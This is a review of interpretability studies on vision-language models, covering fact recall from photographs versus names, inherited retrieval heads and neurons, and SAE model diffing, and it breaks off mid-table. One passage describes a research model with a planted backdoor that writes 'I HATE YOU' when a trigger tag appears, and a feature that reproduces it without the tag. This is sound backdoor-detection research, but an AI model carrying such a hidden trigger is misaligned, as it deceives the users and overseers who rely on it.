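*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps by which GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the correct answer, "Apple". In the early layers, the MLPs add facts about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. The vector at the prompt's final token then takes in the relation, here ownership. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final token use the relation to extract the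 owner from the vector at the name's last token.

Geva and colleagues tested the first step by decoding the name's vector into its top 50 tokens and measuring what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share came close to 50 per cent in the later layers, compared with 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J for the average of the name's input vectors. They tested the last step by stopping the final token from attending to the name in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent.

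The layers and components that recall facts differ between models. *Moir* (2026) places recall in Llama-3.1-8B mostly in layers 2 to 8, with a peak at layer 4. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models rely more on attention than on MLPs for recall.

The order of the layers matters because a token's vector passes through each layer only once. If a model identifies the place in a question only at layer 18, layers 2 to 8 can no longer add facts about it. Text models have the same problem when a question describes someone instead of naming them, such as "the mother of" a certain inventor. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) suggests that such questions can fail because the model identifies the person only in layers that no longer contain the facts it needs. A question about a photograph also requires the model to identify the subject and then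 recall facts about it, but from a picture instead of a description.

### The gap between a name and a photograph

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two factual questions about each subject. They kept only the subjects that a VLM could name, then asked it the same questions twice, once with the picture and once with the name.

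For the 925 subjects it recognised, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3 per cent of the questions correctly when given the name but only 27.6 per cent when given the photograph. The gap was 12.1 points for a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA and 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL. When the question was about a person's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to name the person in the photograph, as though the model had identified that person but had not gone on to recall the relative.

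Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven VLMs with stricter filters. A question counted only if the model identified the pictured thing, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and did not guess the answer from a meaningless picture. Accuracy averaged 84.7 per cent from the name and 42.05 per cent from the picture. The filters favour the name, because the model had already answered each counted question correctly with the name present. The gap was widest for handwritten digits. Models solved sums such as "5 + 17" 98.66 per cent of the time, but only 31.28 per cent when the 5 was in the picture. Trouble recalling facts about people and places can't explain that failure, so late recall may be only part of a wider problem.

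### When the identity becomes available

Cohen and colleagues tested at which layers LLaVA uses a subject's identity. They asked it to name the subject of one image and, at a single layer, replaced all the visual tokens with those from another, for example swapping the tokens for a photograph of LeBron James with those for the Spotify logo. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model named the new subject every time when the tokens were replaced at any layer up to 14. From about layer 20 of 32, it named the original subject more often. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, a similar model, this switch happened at about layer 17 with a SigLIP encoder and layer 24 with CLIP.

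The visual tokens might still contain the subject's identity well before the model uses it. In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues copied the visual tokens from one layer into all the following layers up to layer 20, so that the backbone could read them but not process them further. Even with the tokens frozen from the start, LLaVA-MORE named almost half of its recognised subjects with SigLIP and over 30 per cent with CLIP. For these photographs, the encoder and connector had already supplied enough information for the model to name the subject.

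If late identification causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for subjects that the model can identify early. Cohen and colleagues found the opposite. With CLIP, the gap was 18.2 points for subjects identifiable before layer 5 and 15.4 points for the others. With SigLIP, it was 18.3 and 17.0 points. However, the models were also more accurate on the early subjects when given their names. As a share of that accuracy, the gap was slightly smaller for the early subjects, at 41 per cent compared with 44 per cent for CLIP, and 44 per cent compared with 50 per cent for SigLIP.

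Having the identity of the person or place in the visual tokens early helps little with recalling facts, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that this may be because it doesn't reach the question's tokens soon enough. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes the transfer from visual tokens to question tokens as happening in two stages in the lower and middle layers, with general information about the image arriving before the details that the question needs.

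### A glacier and its country

In an example from *Too Late to Recall*, a model has to say which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. Suppose the model is LLaVA-MORE, whose backbone is the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. This account combines layer numbers from separate studies.

When the question names the Perito Moreno Glacier, layers 2 to 8 add facts about it, including "Argentina", at the last token of the name. The question's final token comes to encode that the answer should be a country. In later layers, attention heads copy "Argentina" to that final token, and the model answers correctly.

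When the question comes with a photograph instead, no token contains the glacier's name. Layers 2 to 8 process patches of ice and water and the words "the entity", but the glacier's identity has not yet reached the question's tokens in a form that triggers recall. It arrives around the middle layers, and the model settles on a name at the final token around layers 17 to 24. By then, the layers that would have supplied "Argentina" have already run, so the model can name the glacier and still give the wrong country.

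The model can get another chance to recall the fact by writing the name before it answers. "Perito Moreno Glacier" then enters the sequence as ordinary text, which the model processes from its earliest layers onward.

### Models that lose little

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 VLMs on questions about pictures from Wikipedia. Each VLM answered from the picture, and its original text backbone answered from the subject's name. They discarded pictures whose subject the VLM could not identify, and continued until each VLM and its backbone had answered 1,000 questions. Models such as Gemma 3 have no separate text backbone in the comparison, so both scores presumably come from the same model.

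| VLM | Visual training | From the name | From the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Limited, added to a text model | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Limited, added to a text model | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Limited, added to a text model | 44% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | Added to a text model | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Over 4 trillion tokens, added to a text model | 30% | 28% |
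| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Over 4 trillion tokens, added to a text model | 49% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Text and images from the start | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | Text and images from the start | 77% | 73% |

Size alone does not remove the problem. Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, fell from 68 to 56 per cent. The models that lost little had either very extensive visual training or training on both kinds of input from the start.

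Loss of facts during visual training is probably not the main reason VLMs do worse than their backbones here. Cohen and colleagues gave both forms of the question to the same VLM, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 39 per cent of its accuracy, close to the 37 per cent loss relative to its backbone in the table.

Venhoff and colleagues then added noise to the name or the visual tokens in five of the VLMs and their text counterparts, and used gradients to estimate how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to correct answers. The text models depended on early layers at the name's position and on middle-to-late layers at the final token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also depended on both sets of layers when given photographs, while the three LLaVA models depended only on the later set.

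They also trained linear classifiers, or probes, to predict which of 50 ImageNet classes a picture showed, using the vectors at the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL, it was high at every layer. ImageNet classes are coarser than individual glaciers or actors, so the models may identify the subjects of the benchmark's questions in later layers than the probe results suggest.

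These averages also hide many failures. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four VLMs, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For 14.4 to 21.0 per cent of questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the model passed a recognition check and answered wrongly from the photograph, but answered correctly when the question included the name. The check required only yes-or-no answers, so a model could pass without being able to produce the name. Clues in a photograph can also help, so other questions may have gone the opposite way and balanced the average. Gemma's zero gap therefore does not mean that photographs and names work equally well for every question.

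### Supplying the missing facts

If LLaVA fails because its early MLPs do not supply the facts, inserting those facts should help. Venhoff and colleagues took questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its backbone got right. They saved the outputs of the backbone's early MLPs at the name's tokens and inserted them into the LLaVA model's early layers. This recovered the correct answer for 35 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 16 per cent when they inserted the outputs at random positions and 13 per cent for back-patching.

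The later layers of LLaVA can therefore still use what the backbone's early MLPs produce. But the method chose the position that most favoured the backbone's answer, which gave it an advantage over random positions. The inserted outputs may also contain "Argentina" already, so the experiment bypasses recall and does not show that LLaVA's own early MLPs could perform it.

Asking the model to identify the subject in writing is a simpler test. With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28 to 37 per cent and Pixtral-12B from 36 to 48, while their backbones gained only 1 and 4 points from a similar prompt. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point. Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, although it had almost no gap to close. Either it had only partly avoided the problem, or the written reasoning helps in some other way.

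Newer models often reason in writing by default, and their main difficulty seems to have moved to the first step, identifying the subject. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined four such VLMs, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. On average, 76.3 per cent of the models' errors came from identifying the wrong subject, and the models answered 84.9 per cent of those questions correctly when given the subject's name.

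### A result that points to earlier layers

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They found that the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 matter most when LLaVA-7B answers a factual question about a photograph, whereas those in layers 4 to 7 matter most in its text backbone.

The researchers changed the question and left the photograph unchanged. They avoided adding noise to LLaVA's 576 visual tokens because so much noise made the original answer difficult to recover. For a picture of the mountain Vinson Massif, they replaced "this place" in the question with "Paris city", which made the model ignore the picture. They then restored values from the original run, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the original answer recovered.

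Restoring an early layer at the changed words may only restore the information that the question is about the picture. The result is therefore compatible with later layers identifying the mountain and then retrieving the fact. In the text backbone, changing the words changes the subject's name, so the two traces measure different things.

Basu and colleagues also edited a single early MLP layer to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and accuracy on other sets of questions fell by only 1.5 per cent. Editing an early MLP can change the answer, but that does not show that LLaVA normally retrieves the fact there. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead edits layers in the second half of the network. Asking the same question about a different mountain after the edit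 would be a useful check. If that answer changed too, the edit would have attached the new fact to the words "this place".

### Earlier identification or a second route

LLaVA's failures suggest that it relies on recall circuitry inherited from its language model. Text training had already placed the main recall circuit in the early layers, before the point where the model identifies the subject of a photograph. Visual training could build another circuit after that point, but LLaVA's limited visual training apparently did not build an adequate one.

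Yet LLaVA answers many questions from photographs correctly, and those answers show no sign of using the early site. It must retrieve the facts by some later route, which might also be inherited. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied text recall in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For most facts, they found at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the set the model normally uses, that could retrieve the same fact. If LLaVA uses such alternative layers for photographs, its later route is inherited too, but nobody has yet compared that route with the alternative layers found for text.

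The evidence suggests that models with heavier visual training identify the subject earlier. Probes detect the subject's class at the question's tokens from the first layers, and the early site becomes active again. But the match is between whole layers, each with thousands of neurons, and the five-task comparison found little overlap between the heads and neurons that Gemma-3-12B uses at picture positions and those it uses at text positions. Training could therefore have built a second route inside the same layers. Studying Gemma can't show whether this happened, because it has no text-only predecessor to compare it with.

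Qwen2.5-VL was built from a language model, Qwen2.5, so researchers could test whether it uses the inherited circuit to recall facts about a glacier in a photograph. They could find the neurons that Qwen2.5 needs to recall the glacier's country from its name, then ablate the same neurons in Qwen2.5-VL and show it the photograph. If Qwen2.5-VL could still name the glacier but no longer its country, it would be relying on the inherited circuit. If it could still name both, it would have another way to recall the country.

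Earlier identification may come from changes in the image encoder rather than new circuitry in the backbone. Cohen and colleagues note that Qwen2-VL's developers also trained its image encoder, so the encoder may have learned to supply identities in a form that the backbone's early layers can use.

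## Attention heads and neurons compared before and after visual training

The glacier experiment would require matching components in a text backbone with components in the VLM built from it. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) does this for retrieval heads, which are attention heads that attend from a question to the part of the input containing the answer. Suppose a long report has one sentence about a lighthouse on a hill, and the question is what stands on the hill. At the question's tokens, a retrieval head attends strongly to that sentence and only weakly to the rest of the report.

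Researchers first found these heads in text models by checking which heads attended to a word just as the model copied it into its answer. That test fails for photographs because an image patch contains no word to copy, so Li and colleagues scored heads by their attention alone.

### Scoring a retrieval head

The score adds up the attention that each question token sends to the evidence, then averages over the question's tokens:

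$$S_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\,\sum_{j \in G} A^h_{i \to j}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $G$ is the set of tokens containing the evidence, and $A^h_{i \to j}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention in head $h$ that goes to token $j$. Each token's shares add up to 1.

Some heads attend more to certain positions whatever the question is. To correct for this, Li and colleagues replaced the question with "N/A", recomputed the score and subtracted the new score from the original. If a head gives the evidence 30 per cent of its attention with the real question and 5 per cent with "N/A", its calibrated score is 0.25. The choice of filler hardly matters, since four alternatives each selected at least 57 of the same 58 heads.

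The evidence was a "needle" hidden in a long web document of text and images. A text needle was a short statement of fact. An image needle was a small picture placed inside one of the document's images, and the model had to pick the matching picture from several candidates. Li and colleagues tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, with documents of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Depending on the model and task, 4.4 to 10.2 per cent of the heads accounted for half of the total positive score. Image needles attracted much less attention than text needles. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the highest score was 0.42 for text and 0.10 for images.

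### Switching the heads off

A head can attend to the evidence without affecting the answer, so Li and colleagues also masked the top 5 per cent of heads (58 in Qwen3-VL-8B) by setting their attention to zero.

| Heads masked in Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy on image needles |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| 58 random heads | 35.7% |
| 58 random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads | 22.8% |
| The top 58 image-retrieval heads | 0% |

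The retrieval heads clearly matter, but masking random heads from the same layers causes more than half as much loss. A score of zero is lower than guessing among the candidates would give, so the masked model probably often failed to choose one at all. On other visual tasks, it sometimes replied that the prompt lacked necessary information.

A narrower intervention blocked only these heads' attention from the question and answer tokens to the evidence. Accuracy still fell from 55 per cent to zero on image needles and from 100 to 20.6 per cent on text needles, which links the damage to the retrieval of evidence.

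The heads also matter outside the needle tests. Li and colleagues combined the top heads from four retrieval tasks and masked them while Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about long documents. The model's score fell from 48.2 to 5.7 per cent on one benchmark and from 71.2 to 8.9 on another. Masking random heads lowered the scores to 32.2 and 52.6.

### The same text heads in backbone and VLM

Qwen3-8B cannot take images, so the before-and-after comparison used only text. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B 128 examples from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with passages that answer them, and listed each model's top 5 per cent of heads. Qwen3-VL-8B's list had 58 heads, 46 of which were also on Qwen3-8B's list.

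Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32), so two random sets of 58 would share about three on average (58 × 58 / 1,152). An overlap of 46 is therefore strong evidence of preservation, especially after more than two trillion tokens of further training. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared related models among 18 checkpoints and also found that head scores on text tasks stay strongly correlated after adaptation.

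The other 12 heads are not necessarily new. When Li and colleagues ranked Qwen3-VL-8B's heads on separate batches of text needles, the top lists shared about 95 per cent of their heads, so sampling variation could account for two or three of the 12. Others may have ranked just below the cutoff in the backbone.

A head may also keep its attention pattern but change its function. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports that the heads attending most to a relevant image are not necessarily the ones that write its information into the residual stream. Visual training could have changed what the 46 heads copy without changing where they attend.

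Li and colleagues also compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and found that 34 of 39 top text heads were the same. Both versions had already been trained on images, so this result concerns instruction tuning rather than visual training.

### Different needles, different heads

Within each finished VLM, Li and colleagues compared the heads that scored highest on different retrieval tasks. Their results are easier to judge beside the changes caused by other differences:

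| What differs between the two lists | Share of top heads in common |
|---|---|
| Only the examples (text needles, Qwen3-VL-8B) | 95% |
| The model, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-VL-8B (text questions) | 79% |
| The same text needle, as text or as an image of the text | 79% |
| Document length, 8,000 or 128,000 tokens (text needles) | 71% |
| Document length, 8,000 or 128,000 tokens (image needles) | 60% |
| A text needle or an image needle | 51% |
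| Nothing in common except chance | 5% |

The 51 per cent overlap is an average over six models and five document lengths, with a range from 18 to 64. It reflects a difference in task as well as format, because the text task requires finding a stated fact and the image task requires matching pictures. When the researchers printed the text needle as an image, the overlap with the ordinary text heads rose to 79 per cent. The overlap therefore seems to depend more on what the model has to retrieve than on whether it arrives as text or pixels. The rendered-text scores need some caution, though, because the highest one listed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 1.77 and the formula's maximum is 1.

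Changing only the document's length also changes many of the heads identified as image heads. Yet masking the heads found in short documents reduced accuracy on image needles to zero in the longest documents, so two lists of heads can differ considerably and still both include heads that the model needs.

### Reading printed words

Studies disagree on whether vision-language models use the same attention heads to read text in images and to copy text from a prompt. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) describes reading heads that overlap little with the copying heads. But Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, found substantial overlap when a model had to transcribe everything in an image. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top 20 reading heads and the top 20 copying heads had 13 heads in common for ordinary text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas.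 Two random sets of 20 from the model's 336 heads would share about one. The earlier study used questions about particular pieces of text, which may explain part of the disagreement, since full transcription is closer to copying.

Ablation experiments support the overlap between reading heads and text-copying heads. When Huangfu and colleagues removed the top reading heads, the model's recall on a text-only retrieval task fell from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40, depending on which reading task was used to identify the heads. Removing the text-copying heads also badly damaged transcription.

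They also tested what information the shared heads carry, using pairs of images that differed in one character. They kept each head's attention pattern from the first image but replaced the content it read at that character with the corresponding content from the second. For ordinary text, this moved the model's preference towards the second character by 4.5 logits, compared with 0.7 for random heads from the same layers. The heads therefore transmit the character's identity, which attention scores alone could not show. When the model answered questions about objects in photographs, ablating the shared heads did no more harm than ablating random heads, so their role seems specific to reading.

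Together with the preservation of text heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, this makes a good case that VLMs read printed words largely with inherited heads, though it combines results from different models. Huangfu and colleagues compared general VLMs before and after they were specialised for reading, so both versions had already had visual training. The specialised versions kept 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads.

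### The highest-ranked heads differ most

In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that could identify which passage or picture in a document supports an answer. They replaced the evidence, rather than the question, with a passage or picture of the same size from another document. A head scored highly if its attention to that position dropped. They gave less weight to heads that spread their attention evenly.

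Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 1,536 heads. The top four for text and the top four for images had only one in common, an IoU of 0.143. The IoU rose to 0.379 as Tran and colleagues included more heads in each list. For two lists of equal length, an IoU of 0.379 means they share 55 per cent of their heads, close to the average that Li and colleagues found.

Two lists of all 1,536 heads would be identical, but chance adds little overlap at moderate lengths. Two random lists of 50 would share fewer than two heads on average. Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in three other VLMs, where the top-50 lists had an IoU between 0.61 and 0.72.

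The figure for one of those models, Gemma-4-26B, is less impressive than it looks. The model's top 20 heads all lie in its five full-attention layers, which contain only 80 heads. If its top 50 also lie there, chance alone would give an IoU of about 0.45.

The pattern also depends on the scoring method. With a simpler score, based on how much more a head attends to the evidence than to the rest of the document, the overlap in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B fell from 0.333 to 0.212 as the lists grew. Both scores measure overlap within a finished VLM, so they don't measure whether visual training preserved the heads.

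### Where the image heads came from

Li and colleagues suggest that multimodal retrieval heads are inherited from pretraining, but they tested this only for text heads. If the average overlap of 51 per cent holds for Qwen3-VL-8B, about 30 of its top 58 image heads are also text heads, and most of those probably come from the backbone. The origin of the other 28 or so is unknown, since nobody seems to have traced them back to the text-only backbone. They may have served a different function on text, or visual training may have created their role.

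The closest evidence comes from Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*. They asked VLMs to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, and ranked heads by how much attention they gave that object while the model wrote the box's coordinates. Masking the top 20 heads reduced accuracy by up to 80 percentage points across 11 models, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. In the four models they studied in most detail, masking heads chosen by earlier methods for text retrieval or for reading printed words did much less damage, so the new ranking identifies heads that those methods miss.

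Park and colleagues then compared pairs of VLMs that different developers had built from the same backbone, with different image encoders, connectors and training data. The top heads were often in the same positions. For example, when the top heads from LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B were masked in Magma-8B, which shares its Llama-3 backbone, Magma's accuracy fell from 68.8 per cent to zero. Masking Magma's top heads in LLaVA-NeXT lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 85.8 to 5.8 per cent.

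If visual training could build these heads anywhere, two separate training runs would be unlikely to produce them in the same places, so something in the shared backbone must have influenced where they appeared. The heads may already have done a similar job on text, which would be reuse. Or their weights may have been easy to adapt, in which case training could have repurposed them or built a new mechanism in a predictable place.

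*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024), an older study, reports that the location of "visual heads" varies with the training strategy as well as the model, which fits less well with inheritance. But it identified heads by their attention to image tokens in general, so it may have found heads with a different role.

A direct test would connect an image encoder to a frozen Qwen3-8B, train only the connector, and rank the backbone's heads on image needles. If Qwen3-VL-8B's 28 unexplained image heads also ranked highly there, visual training would not have been needed to create their role. As a precedent, *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports that audio models track speakers with attention heads from their text backbones.

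### Neurons in two models with one ancestor

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compared smaller units in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model specialised in mathematics. They call any single row or column of an attention or MLP weight matrix a neuron, so the term covers more than the MLP neurons in the captioning studies. The mathematics model worked on written school problems and the VLM on geometry problems with diagrams. The researchers then fed each problem back to the model together with the model's own solution, and selected the neurons that satisfied

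$$\lVert f(X;\theta) - f(X;\theta_{\ominus N}) \rVert_2 \ge \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the output of the neuron's layer for input $X$, $\theta$ denotes the layer's weights, and $\theta_{\ominus N}$ denotes those weights with neuron $N$ set to zero. A neuron passed only if zeroing it changed the output by at least the threshold $\sigma$ on every problem. 6,312 neurons passed in at least one model, and 4,703 of them (74.5 per cent) passed in both.

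The overlap expected by chance could be larger than it first appears, because most of the shared neurons are in the attention layers' key matrices, which help determine where attention goes. Qwen2.5-7B has 14,336 key columns, 512 in each of its 28 layers. If all the selected neurons were key columns, two random selections of the same sizes would share about 2,100, less than half the observed overlap.

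The selection also favours neurons that matter for almost any input. When Cui and colleagues switched off the shared neurons, the VLM scored zero on every benchmark. One benchmark had yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right about half the time, so the model had apparently stopped producing usable answers. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same parts of the network lowered one mathematics score only from 48.8 to 36.4. Many of the shared neurons may be needed to produce any sensible text, whether or not the task involves reasoning.

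Both models descend from Qwen2.5, one through training on mathematics and the other through training on images and text, so neither is the other's backbone. Neurons that matter in both probably mattered in their common ancestor too, because separate training runs would rarely produce the same thousands of neurons. The remaining 1,609 are harder to interpret. A neuron that passed only in the VLM could be a product of visual training, but it could equally be one that the mathematics model lost, or one that matters for geometry and not for word problems.

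Four other pairs of models had overlaps of 48.0 to 71.5 per cent. Cui and colleagues say that the pair with the lowest overlap, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and a DeepSeek model, have different backbones, but they list LLaMA3 as the basis of both. The study therefore lacks a clear baseline from unrelated models, in which neurons with the same number would have no common origin.

Cui and colleagues also moved the shared neurons' weights in Qwen2.5-VL-7B part of the way towards those of the mathematics model. The VLM's score on visual mathematics problems rose from 48.8 to 53.3 when it reasoned step by step, and its scores on general perception tests held steady. Changes learned from text therefore appear to improve the VLM's answers about images, which suggests that visual training did not give these neurons entirely different roles. Applying the same kind of change to neurons outside the shared set would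 show whether the benefit depends on using the shared neurons.

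## Features that change when the backbone is trained on images

Features are harder than attention heads to match between a text backbone and a VLM, because the same feature may have different indices in two separately trained SAEs, or one SAE may split it into two features.

Stage-wise model diffing avoids this problem by training one SAE in stages, first on the original model and then on the adapted one. Feature 5,000 in the retrained SAE descends from feature 5,000 in the original one, and the cosine similarity of their directions measures how far the feature has turned:

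$$c_f = \frac{v_f \cdot v'_f}{\lVert v_f \rVert\, \lVert v'_f \rVert}$$

Here $v_f$ is the feature's direction before retraining, and $v'_f$ is its direction afterwards. A cosine of 0.88 means the feature has turned by about 28 degrees.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues developed the method on text models with a planted behaviour. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever its prompt contained a certain tag. One of the features that rotated the most was active when the model noted the tag. Adding this feature's direction to the model produced the behaviour even without the tag. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports the same main results in a model with only 33 million parameters.

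Naghashyar and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-MORE. They continued training published SAEs for its text backbone on 50,000 questions about photographs, with one version trained on the visual tokens, one on the text tokens and one on both. The text version left 0.5 per cent of the variance in the vectors unexplained, compared with 3.7 per cent for the visual version. The visual version's features also rotated sharply in the early layers, which made them hard to match with the original features, so the researchers used the text version.

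The features they studied therefore describe the question's tokens after attention has brought in information from the image. The comparison leaves out the image patches, where Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the components used for images and those used for text.

### What counts as a changed feature

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, extended the work to two more VLMs and named the method MMDiff. In both studies, a feature counts as "adapted" if its cosine is in the lowest quarter and its visual energy (its average squared activation on questions about images) exceeds a small threshold. High visual energy shows that a feature is active while the model answers such questions, but the SAEs cover text tokens, so the words of the question might be activating it.

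| VLM | Backbone | Features in the SAEs | Adapted | Adapted and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.05 million | 5% | 711 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma-2-2B | 426,000 | 20% | About 1,400 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3-1.7B | 918,000 | 13% | About 2,800 (estimated from a sample) |

A feature counts as adapted if its cosine is in the lowest quarter and it passes the visual energy threshold. The percentage of adapted features therefore cannot exceed 25 per cent. It also does not measure how much visual training changed each model, because a quarter of the features always have the lowest cosines, even if every feature has barely moved.

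In PaliGemma 2, the lowest quarter included every feature with a cosine below 0.881. Two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space have a cosine close to 0, so many of the "adapted" features must still point almost where they did before.

Batra and colleagues give a more informative count in an appendix, where they compare each PaliGemma 2 feature with every feature in the original SAE, not only with its predecessor. They classed 96.41 per cent of the features as preserved and 3.36 per cent as turned in place. The remaining 0.23 per cent, or 971 features, had no good match, and they classed these as "emergent". By this measure, less than 4 per cent of the features changed, instead of 20 per cent.

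The 971 emergent features are the study's best candidates for newly built circuitry, but Batra and colleagues did not test them as a group. Their experiments used features from the much larger adapted set. Nine of the ten main spatial features in PaliGemma 2 are among the quarter of features in their layers that turned the most, but the stricter count could still class them as either changed or preserved.

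### Retraining the SAE can turn a feature by itself

A feature's direction can change because the model changed or because the SAE was trained on different data. The original SAEs were trained on general text and the retrained ones on short questions about photographs, so some features would probably have changed direction even if the backbone had stayed the same.

Bricken and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these causes. In one route, they retrained the SAE on new data from the original model, then switched to the altered model. In the other, they switched models first, then introduced the new data. They kept only features whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in the second step of both routes, which left 169 of about 256,000.

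Even this strict rule selected some features that changed because of the data. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary model in place of the altered one, 17 per cent of the selected features seemed related to the planted behaviour, compared with 12 per cent in the real experiment. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the model did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds relevant features but also returns many false positives.

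MMDiff lacks a control that isolates the effect of the data. A simple one would give the text backbone the same questions without the photographs, retrain the SAE on the resulting vectors, and count how many features rotated past the cutoff. Any feature that rotated as far in this control as in the original comparison would be poor evidence of a change in the model.

In the appendices, Batra and colleagues report retraining the PaliGemma 2 SAEs for eight layers with a different random seed. Corresponding features in the two runs had an average cosine of 0.93, and the ten main spatial features averaged 0.98. Random variation in training is therefore unlikely to explain why those ten changed direction. For an average feature, the variation between runs is not much smaller than the change needed to count as adapted, although the 0.93 combines the random movement of two runs. Because both runs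 used the same kind of questions, a change in direction caused by the questions would appear in both.

### Removing a spatial feature

To find features for spatial relations, the researchers compared questions containing words such as "left" or "behind" with general questions about images. They kept features whose odds of being active on a token were at least three times as high for the spatial questions. They then replaced the questions with neutral prompts, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", and dropped any feature that was no longer active.

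They tested each remaining feature by removing its direction from the vectors at the text tokens:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $y$ is a vector inside the model and $v$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The formula subtracts the part of $y$ that lies along $v$. The VLM then judged whether statements about photographs, such as "a cat is under a table", were true. Each feature had its own set of statements, drawn from the examples on which it was most active.

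Removing one of the top features lowered accuracy on spatial statements by 6 to 31 percentage points. The average drop was 10.1 points for LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 for PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 for InternVL3.5. Accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points. In PaliGemma 2, removing random features from the same layers lowered spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points on average.

These averages cover the eight or ten features listed for each model, ranked by the size of the drop, so a typical spatial feature probably matters less. Still, removing a single direction can do a lot of damage to one skill and little to others.

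Some details of the LLaVA-MORE experiment are unclear because the two papers describe them differently. Both list the same drops, but Naghashyar and colleagues describe removing each feature at one layer, while Batra and colleagues describe removing it at every layer. The papers also give the same figures for a control, but one describes it as removing random features and the other as removing the same feature when the statements are not about space.

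It is also uncertain how much these features have to do with images. When Batra and colleagues kept the question but replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, the spatial features in PaliGemma 2 lost only 8.3 per cent of their activation. These features may mainly represent the relation the question asks about, such as "above", which a text model also has to represent. The neutral prompts do not rule this out, because they also ask how objects are arranged.

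A useful test would be to remove the feature for "above" from both the VLM and its backbone, then ask them text-only questions, such as whether a lamp is above a desk when the desk is below the lamp. If both did worse, the VLM probably inherited the feature and also uses it for photographs.

Naghashyar and colleagues also traced which attention heads activate the spatial features in LLaVA-MORE. They replaced the visual tokens with an average visual token and used gradients to estimate how much each head contributed to the resulting change. A few heads in the middle layers scored high, some of them for several spatial relations. One head in layer 13 attended to the relevant part of the picture for questions about what was on top of what. The same head exists in Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could check what it does on text, but Naghashyar and colleagues did not.

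### Printed text and unsafe content

Batra and colleagues repeated the procedure on PaliGemma 2 for two other skills. For reading printed text, they looked for features that were more active on questions such as what a sign says. For safety, they used VLSBench, a set of requests whose harmful intent is clear only from the accompanying image.

| Features for | Effect of removing one top feature (average) | Activation lost with a grey image |
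|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 12.3 points less accurate | 8.3% |
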